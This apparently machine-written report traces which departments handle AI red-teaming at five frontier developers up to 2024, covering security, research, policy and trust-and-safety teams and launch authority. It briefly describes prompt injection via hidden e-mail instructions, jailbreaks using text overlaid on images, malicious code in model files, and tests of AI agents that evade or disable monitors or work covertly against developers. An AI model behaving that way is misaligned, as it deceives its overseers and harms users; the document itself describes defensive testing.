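# Who owns red-teaming inside frontier AI developers

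## What red-teaming covers and what it means to own it

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI model or product fail or cause harm so that its developer finds the faults before others do. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They red-team a model before releasing it and often afterwards. Their testers may work under a head of security, a research director or a product manager. That placement can affect which faults the testers look for and what happens to a launch when they find one.

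The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. According to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, a 2023 explainer from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, American war games during the Cold War used red for the enemy and blue for the home side. Security specialists borrowed the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them, but the activity changed. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to "red-team" eight language models, which didn't require breaking into anything. They mostly typed prompts that might produce a wrong answer or a fake credit card number.

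Official US definitions do little to narrow the meaning of red-teaming. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the standards agency NIST, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* has a longer version that adds harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and misuse. *AI Red Teaming*, from the cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the term as third-party evaluation, which read strictly would exclude a company's own employees. AI companies use the term for testing by both employees and outsiders.

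Practice varies as much as the definitions do. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six publicly reported exercises and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says that what counts as red-teaming "remains fuzzy" because the organizational structures around it are still forming. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, heard similarly varied accounts from 17 practitioners in China. Those at outsourcing firms described simulated hacking, while one at a social media company described a team of four that watched for keywords on a fixed list.

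### Four jobs under one name

The oldest job in red-teaming is attacking the system as a hacker would. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Microsoft's AI Red Team, the company's central group for attacking AI systems. Testers found that a video-processing application ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component, and that an attacker could upload a specially built file to reach internal resources and gain higher privileges. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. This flaw did not involve the AI model. Other attacks work through the model, as when a scammer hides an instruction in an e-mail and an assistant that summarizes the inbox follows it. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

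Getting a model to produce harmful content is a different job. The same Microsoft team tested a model that reads both images and text, and found that it usually refused typed requests for illegal material but often complied when testers overlaid the malicious instructions on an image. Some of this testing involves no attacker. To test for gender bias, the team asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labeled the resulting figures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it.

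The third job measures dangerous capabilities, meaning whether a model could give serious help with severe harm such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) calls this "frontier threats" red-teaming and lists its main subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and autonomous action by AI. Outside experts in those fields sometimes test a non-commercial version of the model with different safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit misuse). OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that testing an early model without safeguards can reveal new risks from its abilities but may not reveal gaps in the safeguards planned for it. A model may be able to help a weapon-maker and still refuse to, so saying only that experts "red-teamed" it doesn't tell readers whether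 they tested its abilities or its safeguards.

In the fourth job, testers treat the model itself as the suspected adversary and check whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, under an agreement OpenAI announced in November 2026, the evaluation firm Apollo Research is to examine whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether existing safeguards would detect this. The journalist Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI also tested its own monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which AI agents tried to evade or disable them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, places alignment testing (the company's term for this kind of check) at internal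 deployment, when its own staff use the model. Testing only at public launch would be too late to prevent harm the model does inside the company before then.

Different kinds of red-teaming can overlap. Microsoft's team once jailbroke a language model, meaning that it used prompts to get around the model's restrictions, and then connected it to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam from end to end. The experiment both attacked the model's safeguards and measured its ability to persuade.

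### Five departments that can hold the work

Who sits on a red team affects what it finds. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, paid crowdworkers and event attendees with limited time kept to areas where harmful output was easy to produce, while subject-matter experts explored other risks in more detail. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) write in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that technical staff are best placed to find model vulnerabilities, policy experts to find regulatory conflicts, and domain specialists to find effects in actual use. Neither work compares departments, but a department head hires the testers and sets their goals, so it is reasonable to expect the department's measure of success to affect what they find.

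A security department is held accountable for break-ins. Its managers track vulnerabilities closed and incidents avoided, so its testers tend to look for flaws they can reproduce and rank by severity, such as a stolen model, leaked customer data or a successful prompt injection. Safety researchers build their reputations by learning something new about models and defending their findings to other researchers, which makes dangerous capabilities and deception good subjects for them. They may be less interested in a known, dull fault in one product.

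Policy staff write usage rules and deal with governments, and they succeed when the company's rules and promises withstand outside scrutiny. So they will tend to look for outputs that break a law or a public commitment. They also help decide what counts as a finding. According to OpenAI, someone must decide after a round of testing whether each example violates an existing policy or whether the company needs a new one.

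Product teams know the ordinary user best and are well placed to catch what will go wrong on the first day. But they also answer for launch dates and for how many people use the product, which gives them a conflict of interest. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) quotes one person as saying that builders of a new system think about "how great their product is, not how someone is going to destroy it".

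That interviewee worked in trust and safety, the department that writes and enforces rules on harmful content and abuse of a product. TSPA, the field's professional association, lists content review, policy enforcement and incident management among the field's tasks. Protecting users was by far the most common motive among the 47 people Shulruff and Menking interviewed. Many said colleagues saw them as a cost center or as blockers of new products, and they described heavy responsibility with limited autonomy. The interviewees came from across the technology industry, so their experience is only a rough guide to AI developers. The department is naturally suited to testing for the abuses it already handles. At Anthropic, for instance, "Policy Vulnerability Testing" falls under trust and safety and draws on outside groups such as Thorn for child safety and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue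 for elections.

All these are tendencies. A chief executive can give any department other goals, and a good tester will follow a fault wherever it leads.

### Three questions inside the word "own"

Saying that a department owns red-teaming can mean that it does the testing, that the head of the testing team reports to it, or that it decides whether to launch.

Responsibility for red-teaming is often divided. Outside contractors may do the testing for a manager in security, while a product executive sets the release date. Fixing the problems can be another team's job. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's AI Red Team only identifies risks, while product teams have the resources to develop fixes. This division keeps testers from evaluating their own fixes, but it also means that a finding achieves nothing until another team acts on it. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming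 "merely a performative exercise" unless someone tracks and ranks the findings, fixes the problems, and checks that the fixes don't cause new ones.

The reporting line, the chain of managers from a team up to the chief executive, deserves a question of its own because those managers approve the team's budget, judge its head, and are usually the first to hear bad news. A team can have excellent testers and still report to the person whose launch its findings would delay. There is research on the separate question of whether independence from that person improves the testing.

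### From advice to veto

Red-teamers also need enough authority to get their findings acted on. In a hypothetical case, an assistant that reads and sends e-mail is two weeks from launch when a tester discovers that a hidden sentence in an incoming message can make it forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger. The attack works in three tries out of ten, and a proper fix will take a month. The tester's authority determines what happens next.

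- a. With the power to advise, the tester reports the flaw to the product manager, who is free to set it aside. The manager reasons that the attack fails more often than it succeeds, adds it to a list of known issues and launches on the planned day. Nobody more senior need ever hear of it.
- b. Escalation means taking the finding past the product team to someone senior enough to act on it. The tester's superior brings it to the executive responsible for the product. She may still launch on time, but she now does so knowingly and has to answer for it later.
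- c. A launch gate is a step in the release process that a product must pass before it ships. Here a reviewer withholds the signature, and the launch stops unless somebody acts. The product team can take the month, release the assistant without access to e-mail, or ask a higher executive to let it through regardless.
- d. A veto is the power to stop a launch that no one outside the unit holding it can overrule. The product team has to satisfy the unit, and an appeal to the chief executive gets it nowhere.

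The largest practical change comes at the gate, where a product can't launch until someone approves it. At lower levels of ownership, a launch goes ahead unless someone intervenes, so a busy or timid manager can let a finding go unaddressed by doing nothing.

People easily confuse a gate, which lets a reviewer block a release unless executives overrule the block, with a veto, which executives cannot overrule. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a chapter with a 2012 copyright from the company's security rules for ordinary software, requires a Final Security Review before release. If the product team misses a requirement and cannot reach a compromise with its assigned security advisor, the advisor cannot approve the project and the team cannot release it. The team may then escalate to higher management for a decision, with a joint report on the risk and the business reasons for accepting it, so the advisor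 holds a gate rather than a veto. A true veto is hard to establish in any company, because even the chief executive would have to be unable to reverse it, and someone who can replace the head of the unit could still get around it.

A gate also needs a pass mark, which is harder to set for harmful content than for traditional security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to rate, whereas harmful content is a matter of judgment and may appear in one run but not the next. Somebody has to write down before the test whether, for example, three harmful outputs in ten runs count as a failure. Otherwise, a disagreement about the launch will turn into one about the threshold. Ren and colleagues found that red-teaming often happens just before public release, when a delay costs most, which adds to the pressure.

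### What the evidence can show

No frontier developer publishes a full organization chart, so an outsider has to piece the arrangement together from sources made for other purposes.

A job advertisement that names the department and the manager's role shows where the company had put the work on that date. It doesn't show whether anyone took the job or whether the team stayed there after the next reorganization, and an advertisement that doesn't mention authority proves nothing about it either way. Job titles can also mislead because, as Shulruff and Menking note, people who do trust-and-safety work often have other titles, depending on the business. Company web pages and blog posts give more detail on methods and sometimes name the team, but the company chooses what to include. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises and found that the organizers of only three had published specific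 examples of the harmful behavior they found. In some cases the organizers had a fair reason to withhold examples, because details on national security could help an attacker.

Frontier safety frameworks, the published rules by which companies test their strongest models for severe risks and act on the results, are the best source on formal authority. A framework proves that a rule exists, but other evidence is needed to show whether anyone applied it to a given launch. In its 2012 rules, Microsoft told readers not to take them as the exact process it follows on all products.

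System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, are closer to practice because they describe tests on a particular model and the results. They seldom record who argued for delay or who overruled whom, and their layout doesn't show which departments were involved. Kumari notes that Google's documentation for its Gemini models reports content safety and advanced capabilities separately. This could reflect two teams, or one team that wrote both sections.

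Internal memos that reach the press can show a reporting line or a dispute that no official page mentions, but the leaker chose the memo and the reporter chose the passages, so they may not be representative. Testimony under oath is first-hand and carries a penalty for lying, though a witness knows only part of a large company and may have left on bad terms. A court complaint is weaker evidence than either until a judge or jury has tested it. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general described 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reported, and blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are one party's allegations, which may point to documents worth finding but do not establish how OpenAI made its decisions.

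## Up to the end of 2023: separate beginnings in security, research and policy

Each of the five companies began red-teaming AI with specialists it already employed or knew how to find. Microsoft gave the work to security experts, OpenAI's policy researchers recruited outsiders, and Anthropic's scientists wrote papers about red-teaming. By 2023 Google had testers in several departments. Meta used hundreds of employees and contractors but did not publicly name a department in charge. Some of these arrangements were short-lived. By the end of 2023, OpenAI had given up looking for a new head of trust and safety, and Meta had disbanded its Responsible AI team.

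### Microsoft: a security team meets GPT-4

Microsoft's AI Red Team started as a security team. Accounts date its founding to either 2018 or 2019, and 2018 is better supported. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the company officially established the team in 2018, and a Microsoft blog post of August 2023 gives the same year. The founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, also wrote in his SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, that he founded it in 2018. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), a trade-press interview with Siva Kumar, puts the launch in 2019, but the reporter gives that year without quoting him. The team may not have started operating until 2019, though none of these accounts mentions a delay.

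Ray writes in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a 2024 article on Microsoft's website, that Siva Kumar began by gathering cybersecurity experts to look for weaknesses, as the company did with all its products. Like any security department, they worried that an intruder could read the data, alter it or knock the system offline. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states and other persistent, well-organized attackers.

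Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022) gives an example of red-teaming before chatbots. Amanda Minnich, a member of Microsoft's team, had to break into a complex system run by a Microsoft partner, with only one block of code as information. She failed to confuse it with one image and then with several, but gained control by replaying a sequence of images on a loop. Her colleagues looked at whether an attacker could steal a model or reconstruct the private data behind it.

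The team's place in the company changed at least once. In *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, a 2021 episode of the podcast Security Unlocked, the hosts introduced Will Pearce as the AI red team lead inside the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning Group. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing business. By early 2023, Microsoft described an "AI Security Red Team" within Microsoft Threat Intelligence, part of the company's security side. Siva Kumar and Minnich both contributed to that description, so it almost certainly refers to the same team under a longer name.

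Siva Kumar told Tech Brew that an AI Red Team Board governed Microsoft's red team, and that its members were executives from different parts of the company. Such a board could protect testers from any one division. However, Microsoft and Google both declined to tell Tech Brew what share of projects went to their red teams or how those projects were chosen, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a product head could keep a project away from the testers altogether.

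In early 2023 the team still approached its research as a security department would. It found that a hacker who knew nothing about AI could do a good deal of damage to a machine-learning system with ordinary tools. Poor encryption, badly configured workspaces and overly broad permissions all gave openings. The testers also hid malicious code inside a model file by misusing a function meant for mathematical expressions, so anyone who downloaded and ran the file would have run the code too. Microsoft worked with Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download, on a scanner to catch such files.

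GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, didn't fit this way of working. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that his team's tool broke because attacks for earlier systems had no effect on large language models. The team had to rebuild its methods and reconsider what the job was. Someone with no technical skill can provoke a language model into causing harm, so the team added what it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth" to the attackers it imitates. It also began to test what happens to regular users who mean no harm.

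By August 2023 Microsoft was using "AI red teaming" to cover both security testing and tests of fairness and harmful content, such as stereotyping or the glorification of violence. The wider scope also meant more repetition, because a language model's answers vary from one try to the next. Testers had to go through several rounds in the same operation, and Microsoft invested in automation to help them.

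The security team shared the new work with responsible-AI experts. According to the company's August post, those experts red-teamed the base GPT-4 model before Microsoft developed Bing Chat, its search chatbot. Dozens of security and responsible-AI specialists from across the company then spent hundreds of hours red-teaming the chatbot. Testing the base model shows early how people might misuse it and which applications suit it. Testing Bing Chat covered the whole search service, including safety mechanisms that the base model doesn't have.

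Those responsible-AI experts had started separately. According to Ray, Forough Poursabzi had been leading researchers from around Microsoft in studying whether generative models could cause harm, on purpose or through flaws left by training. Ray doesn't say when the two groups joined forces, but Poursabzi and Minnich both contributed to the August 2023 post, so they were cooperating by then. Poursabzi still belonged to Aether, Microsoft's AI ethics and research group, in July 2024. The broader red team thus drew people from more than one reporting line, and it would be wrong to treat everyone who tested Bing Chat as a member of the security organization.

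In October 2023 Microsoft called the AI Red Team "independent of our product-building teams". This description rules out a manager from those teams but does not identify the executive in charge. Microsoft had also committed to independent red-teaming of all high-risk AI systems before deployment, but the commitment did not specify what would happen if a system failed. Decisions on the most capable models went to a separate body, the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI under processes dating from 2021.

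### Google: several teams and two names for the work

Several teams shared responsibility for red-teaming at Google. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a 2023 DEF CON talk by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues, called this "a team of teams approach". Daniel Fabian, a former penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), led Google's red teams for security, privacy and machine learning. Mikel Rodriguez, who had helped lead AI red teams for the US Department of Defense, led ReBl, a red and blue team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Sarah Hodkinson, who came from AI ethics and concentrated on misuse and abuse, managed red teams for research on models that handle more than one medium, such as text and images. The fourth speaker, Thomas Brunner, was an AI red-teamer who had researched how to attack machine-learning systems without access to their inner workings.

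The Google speakers at DEF CON used "red teaming" more narrowly than most AI companies do. They meant simulating an attack from beginning to end, starting with the attacker's identity, goals and abilities. Their example was a crime group that coordinates attacks to get past an abuse-detection system. They called prompting a model for toxic or biased output "adversarial testing", which usually checks one safety policy at a time. This makes Google hard to compare with the other companies, because much of what OpenAI or Meta called red-teaming in 2023 would have counted as adversarial testing under the speakers' definition. A search for Google's "red teams" would therefore miss some of the people who did this work.

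The division of labor depended on how a product used AI. If a product only called a machine-learning service, an ordinary security red team might be enough. During the development of a model, the security red team attacked the infrastructure and the supply chain (for example, training data that outsiders could tamper with), the machine-learning red team joined in research to anticipate threats, and testers probed the model's output. Once Google built a model into a product, all of these groups had work to do. This plan was sensible because a model with access to other software can fail in ways that no single specialist would notice, but it also meant that no single group necessarily saw every finding about a product.

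According to the slides, a machine-learning red team played the attacker, tested how well defenders noticed an attack and responded, and collected data on which defenses worked. It also told "compelling attack narratives" that connected a security risk to its effect on the business. Before an exercise began, the team settled its goals, engaged the company's leadership and identified who would fix what it found. The team described here relied on persuasion. However, the slides can't show that Google's red teams lacked a formal say over launches, because slides for a hacker conference are an unlikely place to publish approval rules.

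Google's ethics staff had been trying to break products for some time before the talk. In June 2022, Tech Brew reported on ProFair, the company's central Responsible Innovation team's program for testing the fairness of products. Testers began with a product's intended and unintended users, then designed tests around characteristics such as religion, gender or sexual orientation. They might check, for example, whether an image classifier performed equally well on different skin tones. Sometimes they held live sessions where one person would report a worrying result and ask the others to reproduce it in another way. Afterwards, they worked with the team that had submitted the product on remedies such as adding more representative training data or giving users clearer controls.

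*Responsible AI at Google Research* (Meier-Hellstern, 2023) describes another group, BRAIDS (Building Responsible AI Data and Solutions), which was part of the Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team in Google Research. BRAIDS built large sets of hostile or accidentally harmful prompts and tools for judging the models' answers. At first people wrote the prompts and rated the answers by hand, which was slow, and the results were inconsistent because the raters had no standard definition of what was safe. The group then wrote guidelines that followed Google's policies and had language models do much of the rating, while people handled the complicated or ambiguous cases.

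BRAIDS supplied tools and prompts meant to let other Google teams find risks in their own products and apply suitable fixes. This spreads the testing widely but leaves more of the judgment to the people who want to launch. By November 2023, a tester at Google could have been working for a security manager, a DeepMind research lead or a director in Google Research. Neither the DEF CON slides nor Meier-Hellstern's article identifies anyone below the top of the company who supervised all three.

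### Anthropic: from crowdworkers to national security

Anthropic took up red-teaming as a research method. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, published in April 2022, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies, then used the results to train it to behave better. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues studied red-teaming itself in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published that August. They collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers on models of three sizes and compared four kinds of model, including one with no safety measures. Only the models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger.

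The researchers released the attacks as a public dataset for others to study. The findings also led to training methods, but at that stage no one gained the power to delay a product as a result. Claude, the company's assistant, was not yet on sale.

The Frontier Red Team had a different purpose, to find out whether a model could help with severe harm. Accounts of when it began differ. According to his biography on the US Congress website, Logan Graham has been Head of the Frontier Red Team since November 2022. In autumn 2023, however, Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* attributed the leadership of this work to a "Member of Technical Staff" and former UK government official who was still launching a new research team. The statement answered a request that the UK government (2023) made to several AI companies before its AI Safety Summit and described publicly on October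 27. Anthropic's statement doesn't name the official, but Graham, who advised the British prime minister from July 2020 to July 2022, fits the description.

The two accounts are compatible if Graham joined in November 2022, did the early work as an individual and later applied his final title to the whole period, as people often do on a résumé. The 2023 statement is better evidence about the team because Anthropic wrote it at the time. On that reading, the research on severe threats preceded the team by up to a year. Anthropic had already published a post on "frontier threats red teaming" in July 2023.

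Anthropic's statement also gives unusual detail about where the work sat in the company. It lists Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security, Societal Impacts and Trust & Safety as teams that drove research on risk, and places the head of the frontier-threats work outside all of them. Societal, safety and security risks overlapped in this work, so any of several teams might have claimed it. Giving it a separate research team kept it from becoming a side task for the security or trust and safety staff. But the statement doesn't name the lead's manager, and the title "Member of Technical Staff" doesn't indicate rank.

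Graham says in his biography that he built the first system to test whether the most advanced models might present national security risks, and that he led projects on cybersecurity, biosecurity and model autonomy. The work he describes shows how far testing had moved from the offensive text that crowdworkers were trying to elicit in 2022. Anthropic gave such tests a formal use in September 2023, when it adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy.

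### OpenAI: outside experts and a missing head of trust and safety

Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* that OpenAI had hired 50 outside academics and experts to attack GPT-4 over six months in 2022. They included lawyers, teachers, risk analysts and security researchers, mostly from the United States and Europe. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most of those Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If those terms applied to all 50, the work took at most 2,000 hours and the testers' fees came to no more than about $200,000. VentureBeat later put the number of outside testers at over 100, but the lower figure is more credible because Murgia spoke to more than a dozen of the testers within weeks of the launch.

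The testers found very different faults. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, had the model suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. After he connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it also found a place to make the compound. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, prompted the model in English and Farsi and found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, reported prejudiced answers about particular groups.

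OpenAI used the findings to retrain GPT-4 before its general release. Lauren Kahn, who studied how GPT-4 might be used in cyberattacks on military systems, and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer during the test period. Pakzad still found overt stereotypes in later versions, and OpenAI acknowledged after the launch that GPT-4 could show bias. The testers influenced what the company fixed, but OpenAI decided how much fixing was enough. Several testers were also uneasy about plug-ins, the links to outside services that White had used and that OpenAI launched soon afterwards. The company responded that it had tested these before release.

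The best evidence on who ran this program comes from Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's Policy Research team and then a successor team, AGI Readiness, named for preparing for AI that can do most of what people can. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published in October 2024, he wrote that the teams he had led started the company's external red-teaming program and drove its first several system cards. He had direct knowledge, though he was also describing his own achievements as he left. His account supports the view that external red-teaming at OpenAI began in policy research, but it does not establish who managed the GPT-4 testers from day to day.

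Policy researchers had good reasons to look for testers outside the company. A security department can hire people who know how to steal a model, but it rarely employs a lawyer from Nairobi or someone who can judge religious bias in Farsi. OpenAI described moving from internal testing to working with outside specialists, who helped list the risks in their fields and evaluate what new systems could do. It had used such specialists for GPT-4 and for the image generator DALL·E 2.

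OpenAI then formalized the arrangement with its Red Teaming Network, which it announced on September 19, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023). The company wanted a pool of experts it could call on at various stages of development instead of recruiting a new group before each major launch. It sought people in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, child safety, linguistics and political science. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the department that managed the network, though the range of fields would suit a program with roots in policy research.

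Members had little control over the work. OpenAI chose who tested which model, and some members might contribute as little as five hours a year. It paid them and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements that could keep their findings confidential indefinitely, though it pointed out that it had often published findings in system cards and blog posts. OpenAI presented the network as a complement to independent audits, which is fair, since experts whom a developer selects and pays can tell it a great deal but can't force it to publish or act.

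Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023, while the outside program was expanding. His team had worked to stop OpenAI's models and products from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom*, an article for The Information, reported that the company appeared to have quietly dropped its search for a successor in the weeks after Sam Altman returned as chief executive, following his brief dismissal by the board in November. One listing dates the article to January 2024, but *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) had already summarized it on December 18.

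OpenAI divided the field among three teams:

- Safety Systems was to see to the safe deployment of advanced models. Its work included protecting users' privacy and keeping models from giving false information, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.
- Superalignment, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, worked on making AI that surpasses human intelligence follow human intentions.
- Preparedness assessed the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which the company builds its products.

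"Split" probably makes the change sound tidier than it was. Safety Systems wasn't new in December. The Verge had identified Lilian Weng as its head in August, when she was recommending GPT-4 for content moderation. It also isn't clear from the reports where the individual members of trust and safety went. The reports do establish that a department of that name was no longer responsible for harmful output, and that OpenAI was handling it alongside other safety problems.

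The new layout left an obvious gap in red-teaming, because none of the published descriptions assigned the outside experts to Preparedness, Safety Systems or Superalignment. Preparedness was the natural home for dangerous-capability evaluations, and Safety Systems for testing refusals and filters. Superalignment was the closest match for the question of whether a model might work against its developers. Preparedness started with one advantage, since OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in the same week as the news about trust and safety. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) noted that the board could overturn safety decisions under the framework.

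### Meta: many testers and no visible owner

Meta's arrangements are less well documented. Tech Brew counted it among the companies that had set up some form of AI red team since 2019. *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming*, Stanford HAI's 2023 notice for a talk by Microsoft's Siva Kumar, also listed Meta among companies whose AI red teams secured their systems. Neither source gives the Meta team's name or department, so they are weak evidence for a permanent unit.

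The best record covers a single language model, which Meta released in July 2023 for others to download and adapt. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 350 people tested it, including employees, contract workers and staff of outside vendors. Among them were experts in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law, civil rights and responsible AI. The developers used the findings for further safety training and tracked progress by counting how many prompts that produced a forbidden answer one tester could write in an hour. For the smallest chat model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

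That measure is useful to a team building a model, because it shows whether the last round of training helped. It is less suited to deciding whether to release a model, because it gives a violation involving a weapon the same weight as any other. The Llama 2 testers were also a temporary group. They included people with expertise in responsible AI, but that doesn't mean the Responsible AI department ran the exercise. The developers who trained Llama 2 received the findings and reported the results themselves.

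Meta founded its Responsible AI team in 2019 to find problems with its approach to AI, such as whether its training data was diverse enough, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had disbanded the team. Verdict's *Meta disbands responsible AI team* adds that most members were to join the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to develop products, and the rest were to join AI infrastructure. Meta wanted to put more resources into generative AI. It said the former members would keep supporting responsible development across the company.

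Such a move has a benefit, since specialists who sit with the developers hear about a product sooner and can influence it while changes are still easy to make. But most of the team would now answer to executives whose job was to ship generative AI, a conflict of interest that arises whenever testers are placed in a product department. Meta had closed another internal check, its responsible innovation branch, about a year earlier. These closures weakened the separation between people who look for harm and people who build products, but no account of them describes what happened to red-teaming.

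### The five companies at the end of 2023

The table shows which department handled red-teaming at each company, according to the latest evidence from 2023. Where no document from the time identifies the department, the table uses later recollections. Companies that divided the work have a row for each known unit.

| Company | Unit | Department | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI Red Team | Security: Microsoft Threat Intelligence in early 2023; independent of product teams in October | Microsoft; Microsoft |
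| Microsoft | Responsible-AI researchers working with the AI Red Team | Aether, the AI ethics and research group (as of July 2024) | Ray |
| Google | Security, privacy and machine-learning red teams | Security, judging by the leader's title | Brunner and colleagues |
| Google | ReBl, the red and blue team | DeepMind | Brunner and colleagues |
| Google | Red teams for research on models that handle several media | Not stated; the leader came from AI ethics | Brunner and colleagues |
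| Google | BRAIDS, for adversarial testing | Google Research, Responsible AI | Meier-Hellstern |
| Anthropic | Frontier threats red-teaming, the later Frontier Red Team | A new research team outside security and trust and safety | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Outside experts and the Red Teaming Network | Began in Policy Research; department at year-end not stated | Brundage; OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Preparedness | One of three safety teams; manager not stated | *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* |
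| OpenAI | Safety Systems | One of three safety teams, under Lilian Weng in August | *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*; The Verge |
| Meta | Testers of Llama 2 | Employees, contractors and vendors; no department named | Touvron and colleagues |
| Meta | Former Responsible AI team | Mostly generative AI products, the rest AI infrastructure | Verdict |

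## 2024 and 2025: the work is regrouped and divided

OpenAI began 2024 with three safety teams and a program of outside testers. By the end of 2025 it had dissolved Superalignment, broken up the policy researchers' team and moved leadership of Preparedness into Safety Systems. Google divided its responsible-AI staff between DeepMind and trust and safety, and Meta began automating product risk reviews. Anthropic kept its best-known red team in the policy division, an unusual choice that it defended publicly.

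### OpenAI: the outside testers lose their home team

In early 2024 policy researchers still ran OpenAI's outside red-teaming. According to the speaker biography for her talk *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), posted that March, Lama Ahmad was on the Policy Research team and led the company's red-teaming efforts. This fits Miles Brundage's claim that his group had started the external program. Ahmad also ran outside audits, projects that asked the public for its views, and a program that gave outside researchers access to OpenAI's models.

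In the talk, Ahmad called red-teaming a "full stack policy challenge" that begins when a model is still an idea and needs people from many teams. A finding might lead to a change in the model, a list of blocked keywords or a new policy. A policy team can draft a policy, but it depends on engineers on other teams to change the model or block keywords.

OpenAI began breaking up its safety teams in spring 2024. Superalignment's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May, and Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. Superalignment had never been the company's main red team, but without it, no department was obviously responsible for testing whether a model might work against its developers.

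Departures continued over the summer. In August the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He thought the others had given up individually. By October another article in Fortune (2024) was describing the loss as around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff". That could be a much larger group. It might include people who test whether a chatbot refuses requests for hate speech, whom Kokotajlo may not have counted. Neither figure measures how many red-teamers left.

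In October 2024, Brundage resigned and OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, the team he had led after Policy Research. This was the change that mattered most for the outside testers. Brundage wrote that the team's economists would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and its other members would join various teams. He was also transferring some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Josh Achiam was building. In describing these arrangements, he didn't mention external red-teaming.

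Fortune took the closure as a further sign of OpenAI's shifting focus on safety. Brundage said he left because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and because he felt he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision, according to NBC DFW. A team built around a senior adviser may well break up when he leaves, even if nobody meant to weaken it, but the outside program still lost the group that started it.

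About four weeks later OpenAI published its fullest account of that program, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024), which explains how the company plans such testing. The title page lists Ahmad, Sandhini Agarwal, Michael Lampe and Pamela Mishkin but doesn't give their teams. According to other documents, Ahmad was on Policy Research in March, and Mishkin led the economists in AGI Readiness until shortly before it closed. At least two of the four thus came from groups that Brundage had led, so the paper is best read as an account of work that began there. It doesn't establish who managed the program in November.

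The credits for o1, a family of models that OpenAI began releasing in September 2024, list Ahmad, Lampe and Troy Peterson under external red-teaming, four people under internal red-teaming, and 17 under Preparedness evaluations. No name appears on more than one of these lists, so the company was evidently treating the three as separate jobs. Credits are a poor guide to reporting lines, though. These list Aleksander Mądry under safety leadership, even though OpenAI had removed him as head of Preparedness in July.

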